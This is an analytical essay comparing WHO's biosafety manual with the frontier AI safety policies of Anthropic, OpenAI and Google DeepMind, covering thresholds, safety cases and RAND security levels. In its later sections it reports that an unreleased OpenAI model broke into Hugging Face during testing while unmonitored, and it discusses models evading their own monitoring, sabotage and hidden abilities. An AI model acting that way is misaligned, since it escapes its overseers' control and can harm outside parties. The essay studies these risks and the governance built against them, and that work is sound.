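| Culture of less than 50 ml to study strains | High | Core requirements and a safety cabinet | Low to medium |
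| Culture of more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Core requirements, a safety cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
| The same procedures with a globally eradicated organism | Very high | Maximum containment measures | Medium |

A medium risk calls for extra controls in the third row, but in the last two rows a medium risk remains after the controls. A laboratory therefore can't decide from the ratings alone whether to go ahead, because that depends on the level of risk it has decided to accept. The ratings are also open to argument, since WHO rates exposure as "likely" for the 50 ml culture and only "possible" for the one above 10 litres, without explaining why.

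### One virus, two procedures

When it launched the manual, WHO (2021) cited COVID-19 testing as a good example of the approach. A laboratory might run PCR tests on patients' swabs or grow the same virus in large volumes. The official guidance specifies controls for both activities but doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of harm from either, so the ratings in this example are only illustrative.

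The laboratory first compares the two activities. A swab holds a small sample, and the test doesn't require growing the virus. According to WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2024), a chemical solution in common test kits inactivates the virus without heat. Large-volume culture produces a great deal of live virus, so a spill would expose staff to far more of it. In either case, the laboratory needs to know which variant it has and whether its staff are well trained. It should also ask whether they are under pressure to produce quick results, since this makes mistakes more likely.

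An assessor might rate exposure during the PCR test as unlikely and its consequences as moderate, which makes the initial risk low. For large-volume culture, the assessor might rate exposure as likely and the consequences as moderate, which makes the risk high. If the variant were new and the assessor rated the consequences as severe, the risk would be very high.

The strategies differ too. For the PCR test, the laboratory can inactivate the virus early and then work with harmless material. But a laboratory that grows the virus needs it alive, so it has to isolate the virus and protect the staff, or consider whether a smaller volume would be enough.

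For the PCR test, WHO recommends the core requirements plus extra controls, including a safety cabinet or similar device for handling the sample before inactivation. It describes these as corresponding to BSL-2. For large volumes of infectious material, it recommends measures that correspond to BSL-3. Its additional precautions for newly emerging variants include sealed centrifuge containers that staff load inside a cabinet, clothing that fully covers the forearms, and a respirator if the assessment supports one. WHO allows staff to run some rapid tests on an open bench, provided that the local assessment permits it, the room is well ventilated, and the staff are well trained and not rushed.

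WHO's guidance also shows how review can change containment measures. In January 2021, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2* assigned all culture of the virus to BSL-3, in a containment laboratory with inward airflow. By March 2024, vaccines protected against severe illness, and WHO allowed culture under measures corresponding to "BSL-2 or higher", depending on the local assessment. It kept the stricter measures for large volumes, and for high concentrations of variants that were worrying or poorly understood.

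The example shows that safeguards should depend on the procedure as well as the organism. It is a weaker argument for abandoning levels, since WHO translates its own recommendations into BSL numbers. A rule-maker could write a fixed scheme that assigns a level to each procedure, and the manual lists regulation by activity among the approaches governments already use. Agencies that kept biosafety levels also responded to what scientists learned about the virus, for example when it was moved to a lower risk group in the US.

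### The tiers that remain

The WHO manual of 2020 still has three tiers, although Kojima and colleagues wrote in 2018 that core requirements would replace defined biosafety levels. Activities with a very low or low initial risk need only the core requirements. Those with a medium or high risk usually also need heightened control measures, and the few with a very high risk need maximum containment measures.

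The core requirements apply to every laboratory that handles biological agents, and WHO states many of them as firm rules. Staff must be trained, laboratories must restrict entry, and nobody may draw liquid into a pipette by mouth. Every laboratory room must have a hands-free washbasin. CDC does not require one until BSL-3, so on this point WHO's minimum is stricter than CDC's BSL-2. WHO expects the core requirements to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.

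Each laboratory chooses the heightened measures that address its particular risks. The options include sealed windows, an anteroom, filtered exhaust air, safety cabinets and respirators. If a procedure creates an aerosol, for instance, the laboratory should choose a measure that captures aerosols. WHO says laboratories cannot assume that engineering is always better than protective equipment. In this middle tier, WHO gave up fixed packages of measures. But a laboratory can now adopt the doors of a BSL-3 laboratory without the ventilation, and it then depends on its assessor to notice the gap.

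The maximum containment chapter is much closer to a fixed package. WHO says that it cannot give one set of requirements for every situation, and that the choice of design features depends on the risk assessment. Yet most of the chapter consists of instructions. For example:

- Staff must change all their clothing and shoes on the way in and out, and may not work alone.
- The laboratory must be able to watch and record what people do inside.
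- Exhaust air must pass through two high-efficiency filters in series, and the laboratory must have the filters tested at least once a year.
- All waste water from the cabinets, suit area and suit showers must go through heat or chemical treatment before discharge.

The risk assessment determines smaller matters, such as whether to install drains, whether air may recirculate within the laboratory, and how often to test the protective suits. ABSA International says this chapter's subsections can be considered prescriptive, with little operational detail.

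WHO therefore left least to local judgement where a mistake could be catastrophic. Frontier AI policies mostly address catastrophic risks, so their closest comparison is this chapter rather than the flexible middle of the manual. The comparison is imperfect because designers of maximum containment laboratories have decades of experience with filters and airlocks, and AI developers have no similar experience. Still, anyone who cites the manual as a reason to drop fixed requirements for the most dangerous AI systems is relying on the part that is least relevant to those systems.

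National law also limits local choice. WHO tells laboratories to consider national regulations and guidelines before selecting controls, and accepts that these may include compulsory lists. Kojima and colleagues would prefer governments to put specific measures in guidelines or standards, which are easier to change than legislation, but they don't propose leaving laboratories without oversight.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

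WHO acknowledges that, under its approach, assessments and controls "may vary considerably from laboratory to laboratory" and between regions and countries. It attributes this to differences in money, staff, buildings, electricity supply, weather and regulation.

Some of this variation is intended, because a laboratory in a region where a disease is common can reasonably take fewer precautions against its spread than one in a region where it is unknown. Other variation comes from disagreement among experts. For large volumes of SARS-CoV-2, WHO recommends controls corresponding to BSL-3, while CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024) set a minimum of BSL-2 even for culture and refer laboratories working with 10 litres or more to further federal guidance.

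Variation in the acceptable risk itself is harder to defend. WHO says that, where national law and policy do not settle the matter, each organisation must set its own acceptable risk in proportion to its "situation and resources". Two laboratories could plan the same work with the same controls, agree that the residual risk was medium, and reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed. The one that went ahead might have done so only because it had less money. WHO recognises this danger and says that laboratories must not raise their acceptable risk unnecessarily to avoid paying for controls, and that the work should not proceed if the resources are not available.

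That is a good rule, but someone has to enforce it. The manual describes a biosafety committee that reviews safety independently, but the committee reports to the organisation's own senior management. WHO also suggests considering how the local community and the wider public see the risk, on the grounds that this may calm people who would otherwise resist the laboratory's work. That is much less than giving them a say in the limit. A strong regulator can narrow these choices through the law, but where there is no biosafety law, the managers who would have to pay for better controls also decide how much risk the neighbours should bear.

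## How Anthropic moved from lists of controls to required arguments

Anthropic changed the form of its requirements over several versions of its policy, whereas WHO did so in a single edition of its manual. Anthropic replaced the detailed ASL-3 controls more than a year before it stopped setting out future levels. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4 as current. That version took effect on 8 July 2026 and is the ninth since September 2023.

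The table below draws mainly on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which both include a change log.

| Version | Trigger | Required protection | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | A preset test shows a dangerous ability to help with misuse or to operate alone | The whole ASL-3 package, including some specific controls | Whether the safeguards meet broader goals, such as making theft unlikely |
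| 2.0 (October 2024) | The company cannot show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold | The safeguards tied to that threshold, mostly stated as results | Which tests to run, which controls to use, and whether the evidence is good enough |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | The same, with four thresholds for weapons and AI research | ASL-3 safeguards at the two lower thresholds; ASL-4 safeguards, still undefined, at the two higher ones | The same, and what ASL-4 should contain |
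| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | The company decides that it has reached one of four described thresholds | ASL-3 protections or better for weapons; company plans and published Risk Reports for other dangers | Whether a model has reached a threshold, and what makes an argument for safety strong |

### October 2024: showing that a model is far from danger

In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could mean a model or the safeguards on it. From version 2.0 it meant only the safeguards, and Anthropic described models by their abilities. The company wanted to aim safeguards at particular abilities instead of broad categories of model. Biosafety had a similar problem with risk groups and containment levels.

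Anthropic also withdrew one of its two original triggers, a model's early ability to copy itself and operate without help. The company now thought that this ability, at the level it had described, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. It kept the ability as a checkpoint that prompts further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. A laboratory that built safeguards to meet such a trigger would have wasted its money, which illustrates the risk of fixing requirements early.

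The preset tests went too. In their place, Anthropic required an affirmative case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. The company took inspiration from safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By version 2.1, staff had to do four things to make the case:

- Identify the most likely and most serious threats, including who might attack and what they would need from the model.
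- Run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain why it got the results it did.
- Try as hard as a realistic attacker would to get useful results, using a version of the model without safety training that might hide its abilities.
- Forecast informally whether further training or better techniques would change the results before the next round of tests.

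Suppose a preset test has ten tasks and a pass mark of five, and a model completes four. Under a simple pass mark, the model stays at its current safeguard level. Under the newer rule, staff have to ask why it failed the other six. If a better prompt or an extra software tool would have let it complete two of them, its score does not show that it is far from the threshold.

If staff could not show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it, as it did with Claude Opus 4. Version 2.0 left more to judgement than version 1.0, but it also required more protection when staff were in doubt. Case-by-case assessment can therefore be strict if the company has to prove that a model is safe enough for weaker safeguards.

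Anthropic said it dropped preset tests because they might miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed so often that asking the board to approve each one was impractical. The second reason is understandable, but the change removed a check on staff, who no longer needed the board's approval to replace a test they thought had triggered too early.

The ASL-3 safeguards changed in the same way. Record-keeping is a simple example. In 2023 Anthropic had to keep a model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. By version 2.1 it had to show that it could find and fix attacks promptly, with "any necessary retention of logs". An outsider has to know a good deal about the company's defences to judge how long logs need to be kept. The corresponding entry in version 3.4 doesn't mention logs.

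Version 2.0 also let safeguards vary with the use. Any system open to the general public still had to pass intensive trial attacks. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring. This part of the policy's history most resembles WHO's approach of matching precautions to the procedure.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls besides the late round of tests. Staff had replaced the sample tasks named in the 2023 policy with ones they considered better, without formally amending the policy. They had not built the promised sixfold margin into the tests in one area, because they could not confidently predict such a margin with their methods. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several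 answers.

Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The sample tasks and the sixfold margin support the first conclusion, since Anthropic had committed itself to details that turned out to be poor or impossible to deliver. The missing techniques support the second, since a checklist would have caught the omission.

### March 2025: thresholds that did not form levels

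Version 2.1 set two thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. The lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. For models that reached it, Anthropic required both the deployment and the security safeguards of ASL-3. The lower research threshold was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. There, Anthropic required only the security safeguards of ASL-3, plus an affirmative case about misaligned goals, meaning goals the developers did not intend. The company had to identify the main risks from a model with such goals and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

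A single package of controls no longer fitted, because a model might do a junior researcher's job well and still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon. Filtering questions about viruses would do little to make that model safer, but the theft of its weights could still be a serious problem.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would still describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

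The reasoning is sound but incomplete. BSL-3 works as a package because most of the controls it adds address one hazard, airborne infectious organisms. Skill at AI research and skill at making weapons don't lead to harm by a common route. But the 2023 promise also set an early deadline, and Anthropic could have kept one for each threshold separately. The deadline it did keep could fall just before the dangerous model arrived, when the company had the most to lose by asking for demanding safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 with ASL-4 still undefined. The 2023 promise would have required it to define ASL-4 first, at least if Anthropic counted Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model.

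Version 2.1 set no threshold or safeguards for sophisticated cyberattacks. Anthropic put them under "ongoing assessment", partly because the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the same thresholds and safeguards, except that it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop.

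### February 2026: arguments instead of the next list

By early 2026 Anthropic was already writing arguments about individual models when it could not settle whether they had crossed a threshold. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower research threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

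Two weeks later Anthropic released its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite. The company said it could not yet give much detail in advance about which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It would instead recommend arguments for safety, and it hoped to make these recommendations more specific over time.

Version 3.4 has an appendix on what became of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic still uses them to describe the protections on its existing models. For future abilities, it has found that "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid". It prefers to state what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers or other actors it should address.

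This finding rests on less experience than the wording suggests. Anthropic never published a list of controls for ASL-4, so it can't have found one too rigid in practice. It replaced its detailed 2023 list for ASL-3 seven months before any model ran under that level, so it learned mostly about outcome-based requirements from running ASL-3. Its better reason for not writing a list for future models is that it doesn't yet know what to put on it.

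The rewrite also made many of the requirements less binding. In earlier versions, Anthropic committed to the safeguards for each threshold. Version 3 lists in separate columns what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry. The strong arguments are among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally and unconditionally. Williams and Freund note that the affirmative case for AI research had been a commitment, while the strong argument that replaced it is a recommendation.

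Anthropic could have made either change without the other. It could have promised to stop work unless it had a strong argument, which would have been flexible but still binding. It could also have published a rigid, detailed list of controls only as a recommendation. Criticizing the rewrite for weakening a promise is therefore not in itself an objection to requiring arguments.

Anthropic still has to publish its reasoning in Risk Reports, which must discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, whether it meets the recommended standard, and whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. But outside certain scenarios that depend on competitors, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop if it falls short of that standard.

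The thresholds in version 3.4, in simplified form, are as follows:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Argument recommended for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
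| **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same, but for well-funded and well-staffed attackers too |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have the access and skill to carry out serious sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
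| **Automated research.** AI can replace the company's researchers and engineers, or plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | Research stronger security; log and analyse AI development; test models' behaviour; improve trial attacks; publish Risk Reports with outside review | Users backed by leading states, insiders with full access and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause catastrophe |

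Versions 3.1 to 3.4 reworded some thresholds and adjusted the rules for reports, but kept this structure.

The recommendations still use numbered levels. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic expects a strong argument to need security roughly in line with SL4, one of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund describe SL4 as protection against theft by state-level attackers. A developer may be able to justify something else, since the right level depends on who might plausibly attack. Still, "SL4" is a much more specific target for an engineer than "a strong argument". In its own plan for novel weapons, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which was not meant to stop a state that targeted the company.

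### Existing weapons: from threshold to argument

The first row of the table most clearly shows how a required argument differs from a list. Its threshold has hardly changed since version 2.1. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from it and specified that the chemical or biological weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage, but the threshold is still significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

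Anthropic promises to keep the ASL-3 protections for its own models, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It may change the details as long as the measures don't become less robust. The company also expects to meet the industry recommendation, but won't guarantee it because attackers keep adapting.

The recommended argument must show that the model does not significantly raise the chance of an individual or a fairly small team causing a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. To address misuse of the product, a developer will probably need to restrict what the model does or quickly detect and act on misuse, and to make a strong case that attackers cannot reliably get around these measures for long. To guard against opportunistic theft of the weights, it will probably need precautions such as central control over software updates and other companies'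 applications.

Suppose one developer offers a model to the public, while another offers a similar model only to 12 vaccine laboratories that it has vetted. Because anyone can try to misuse the public model, the first developer probably needs classifiers and evidence that jailbreaks do not keep working. The second might rely more on vetting and monitoring its few customers. Both have to protect against theft, which vetting customers does not prevent. If both had to follow a list of controls written for the public service, the second developer might have to build filters that add little. A list written for the vetted service would leave the public model poorly protected against misuse.

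The weakness of the argument is the word "significantly". If a model doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, one developer could call the increase significant, while another could dismiss it as only 0.01 percentage points. Version 3.4 sets no figure that would settle the disagreement. The 30-day rule for logs may have been a crude proxy for safety, but it left developers less room for interpretation.

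Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include duties to assess risk, along with testing, auditing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Until a third party takes on this role, the company that makes the argument usually decides whether it is strong enough.

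A full argument is much longer than a row in a table. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the case about misaligned models has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic supports this claim with four narrower ones, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models adversarially, the new models' training, and tests of their behaviour.

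This structure lets a critic dispute a specific step, for instance by denying that experience with earlier models is a good guide to more capable ones. A list of controls has no such steps, and a company can complete every item without showing that the items together are enough. But several claims in the argument are estimates, such as "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which readers can understand but can't easily verify. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold.

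### What is still fixed

Anthropic has only partly abandoned fixed levels. It still writes thresholds in advance, and reaching one changes what the company plans or recommends. The ASL-3 protections remain as a minimum for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite did not lower any existing safeguard. The rewrite removed the tiers above ASL-3, which Anthropic had never clearly defined.

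Anthropic's policy has become more precise about procedure and less precise about safeguards. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must share the full text with at least 200 employees. When it conducts a full external review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of the board receiving it and asks them to comment within 30 days. Kaplow's theory favours rules like these for matters that change little from one model to the next.

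Version 3.4 drops the sequence of steps that Anthropic previously had to follow when a required safeguard was missing. Under version 2.1, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It also could not train a model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security was ready. Under version 3.4, the company says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, but its explicit commitments to delay all depend on what competitors are doing.

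Anthropic has since reported meeting one of the new thresholds, the one for automated research, in a filing of 10 November 2026 for its share offering (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

The nearest equivalent threshold in version 2.1 was AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. If a model had met it, Anthropic would have had to define and meet at least the ASL-4 security standard, unless it used a footnote that let it lower its requirements because of competitors. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out the plans in the fourth row of the table and report on them, with outside review, but it does not have to reach SL4. The rewrite substantially changed what Anthropic must do when a threshold is met, although the definitions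 differ enough that the same evidence might not have met the old one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 of the policy sets no fixed obligation to pause but leaves Anthropic free to do so whenever it sees fit. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the policy when the company will pause or what would let it resume.

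### Anthropic's reasons and WHO's

WHO and Anthropic both concluded that fixed packages were too rigid, but for largely different reasons. WHO thought that levels hid differences scientists already understood, such as the one between running a PCR test and growing a large culture of the same virus. Anthropic's main difficulty was that it did not know which safeguards future models would need, or how to tell reliably when a model needed them.

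WHO also had much more experience than Anthropic. It had published its manual for 37 years when it released the 2020 edition, and could draw on decades of laboratory practice. Anthropic rewrote its policy after 29 months, with nine months' experience of running ASL-3. WHO could tell laboratories what a safety cabinet does and let them decide whether they needed one, but AI developers often have to decide whether to rely on a safeguard while they are still finding out whether it works.

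Kojima and colleagues argued that many laboratories were paying for containment that their work did not need. Anthropic, by contrast, still recommends security against states for the most dangerous models, but says that one company may be unable to provide it alone and could fall behind less careful competitors if it stopped to try. It notes that RAND itself describes the even higher SL5 standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

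That argument concerns what one company can promise, and WHO's experience does little to support it. Under the WHO manual, a laboratory that cannot afford the controls its work requires should not do the work. The manual better supports Anthropic's 2024 changes, which treated the model and its safeguards separately and let the safeguards vary with the use.

WHO kept fixed, detailed requirements for maximum containment, the top of its scale. Anthropic's firmest commitments are nearer the bottom, covering safeguards it already runs against individuals and small groups, while security against hostile states is only a recommendation. This is understandable because Anthropic does not yet know how to provide that security, but it means the policy is least strict where the harm could be greatest.

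## Mixed schemes: fixed minimums and triggers with tailored controls

Rule-makers can also set fixed requirements for whatever is common to every case and easy to check, and leave the rest to documented judgement. WHO's core requirements work this way in ordinary laboratories. An AI developer could likewise be required to test every model every six months and have a second person approve access to the weights, but it would choose its own filters and explain the choice.

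David Gillum and three co-authors argue for something similar in *Charting a New Course for Biosafety in a Changing World* (2022). They want laboratories to assess the activity and the site rather than rely on lists, which go out of date and can become paperwork that takes time from research without making anyone safer. They also want a minimal level of safety everywhere, including in private and amateur laboratories. American guidelines on DNA research, first issued in 1976, relied on the threat of withdrawing federal money, so institutions that received none could treat them as optional. But Gillum and his co-authors would base the minimum on a risk assessment for each institution, region and country, and it would offer little protection if laboratories could lower it by assessing themselves generously.

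A scheme can fix a minimum set of controls, a trigger for stricter ones, or a default package that people may depart from if they give reasons. National biosafety rules mainly use default packages, while AI companies mainly use fixed triggers.

### National biosafety rules since 2020

The United States, the European Union and Canada all kept numbered levels after WHO stopped using them as its starting point.

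The sixth edition of the American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, came out in the same year as WHO's manual and makes choosing a biosafety level part of a six-step risk assessment. After assessing the organism and then the procedures, staff choose a level and any extra precautions. They then review the plan with biosafety specialists, check that workers are competent and equipment is sound, and repeat the assessment regularly. The result is a numbered package of controls with additions, rather than the list of individual controls that WHO's procedure produces.

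In the EU, Directive 2000/54/EC sets binding containment levels to protect people who work with biological agents. Employers must assess the risk, but they must also handle group 2 agents at containment level 2 or higher, group 3 agents at level 3 or higher, and group 4 agents at level 4. They can therefore raise the level based on their assessment, but they can lower it only where the law makes an exception. The directive allows exceptions for some group 3 agents, such as HIV, because they do not normally spread through the air. For these agents, member states may decide that some measures are unnecessary in particular circumstances, after considering the activity and the quantity involved.

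The directive also mixes fixed and flexible requirements within a single level. Its table of laboratory measures marks some entries "yes" and others "recommended". "Recommended" means the employer should apply the measure unless the risk assessment indicates otherwise. At level 3, filtering exhaust air is compulsory, but keeping the room at lower pressure than the outside air is only recommended.

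The European Commission used this flexibility when it added SARS-CoV-2 to group 3 in June 2020. It allowed laboratories to use procedures equivalent to level 2 for diagnostic work that did not grow the virus. For work that did, it required level 3 and made the lower air pressure compulsory. WHO left much of this tailoring to each laboratory, but the Commission did it once for all of them. Laboratories without a skilled assessor could follow the Commission's rules, though they had to wait for officials to update them when the science changed.

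The third edition of the *Canadian Biosafety Standard*, which took effect in April 2023, also keeps containment levels. Laboratories need a federal licence for most work with human pathogens, and the standard sets the conditions they must meet. Federal agencies assess the organism and assign a containment level. The laboratory then assesses its own activities to decide how to meet the requirements, many of which specify a result but not a method.

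The future of the American system is less certain, because in 2025 NIH began an effort to modernise biosafety oversight and is reconsidering the role of risk groups. If it follows ABSA International's advice, it will keep the risk groups but give them less weight.

Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* criticises regulations that still prevent laboratories from matching precautions to risk, but it also reports a severe shortage of people who can assess risk. A country with few assessors would gain little from a rule that required thousands of separate assessments. It might do better with default levels and a few exceptions decided by experts, as in Europe.

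### OpenAI's thresholds and the arrival of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with basic training who want to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

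A High model needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and the kinds of safeguard depend on which ability is rated High. All three abilities call for security controls, but only biology and cybersecurity call for safeguards against misuse by customers. Cybersecurity also calls for safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, since a model skilled at hacking might get around its own monitoring.

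The security controls are the part of OpenAI's framework most like a fixed list. They require multi-factor authentication, staff on call around the clock, outside audits, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. For misuse, the framework gives only examples of safeguards and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist. Staff have to identify how a particular deployment could lead to severe harm, choose safeguards, and set a measure and a pass mark for each. They might argue that attackers cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy customers have access. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the argument and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

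A review on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticizes the safeguard sections because they generally don't specify how much assurance the company needs, and so commit it to little. That is a fair description of the rules for High models, which require OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but let its own staff choose the pass marks. The rule for Critical models was much firmer. OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

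OpenAI had to apply that part of the framework in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It began introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for the weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and could trigger a security response. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

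The threshold led OpenAI to stop some work. But the 2025 framework had left the Critical standard blank, so the company specified the stricter controls only once it had the model, when a delay would hurt it most. Anthropic created the same problem when it put off defining ASL-4. A fixed trigger gives much less protection if nobody has decided in advance what must happen before work resumes.

During testing that summer, another of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The case bears on minimums because OpenAI had in effect tailored the safeguard to an estimate of danger, and the estimate was wrong.

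OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Programs check every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin estimates that this adds about 20% to computing, so a $100 million training run would cost about $120 million. Some of that money will be spent monitoring runs in which nothing would have gone wrong. Such wasted spending is usual when a rule covers too much, but this rule also protects against the mistake that OpenAI had just made.

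OpenAI said in August that most of the framework dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems, and that it was rewriting it. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still referred to High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI is therefore adding compulsory controls and required arguments to a scheme that began with thresholds.

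### Google DeepMind's framework and RAND's security levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous ability. It prescribes a process for deployment safeguards instead, on the grounds that these depend more on the ability in question and need repeated adjustment.

The main triggers in Google DeepMind's framework are Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels for less serious but still significant risks. A model should pass an alert threshold before it reaches a critical level, and Google DeepMind sets that threshold low enough to give warning before the next full assessment.

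When a model reaches either kind of level, staff develop deployment safeguards and assess the residual risk. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case. They may consider how many people will use the model, how well the safeguards withstood attacks, and how often people have tried to cause similar harm. A small private trial can therefore have weaker safeguards than a public release. An internal governance body must accept the residual risk before an outside release or a high-risk internal use.

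The recommended security levels come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| RAND level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations |
| SL5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations |

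RAND's security levels differ from biosafety levels because each is defined by the result it must achieve. RAND also describes concrete measures for each level, but Google DeepMind stresses that it adopts only the goals and principles, and quotes RAND's warning that the measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two companies could aim for SL3 with different equipment, but each would still have to show that its security would probably stop a criminal gang.

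The levels are useful as common targets. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, and Anthropic recommends roughly the same security for models that automate research. An engineer at either company therefore knows roughly which attackers to plan for. Judging whether the company has met the target still takes tests and judgement, and the attackers who matter most will not take part in those tests.

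Choosing the target also involves judgement. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, yet it recommends only "Security level 2+". It reasons that defenders could use AI to adapt after a theft, so stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the same kind of ability. The companies' thresholds differ, so this doesn't show that either is wrong, but a shared scale of security levels doesn't produce agreement about which level a danger deserves.

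Level 2+ is also Google DeepMind's own invention. It starts with RAND's SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, for example through background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a constant search for intruders. It suits dangers that fall between two of RAND's levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a newsletter on frontier risk, counts it among the update's main improvements. But companies become harder to compare as they create more of their own half-steps, and easy comparison was one of the main attractions of a shared scale.

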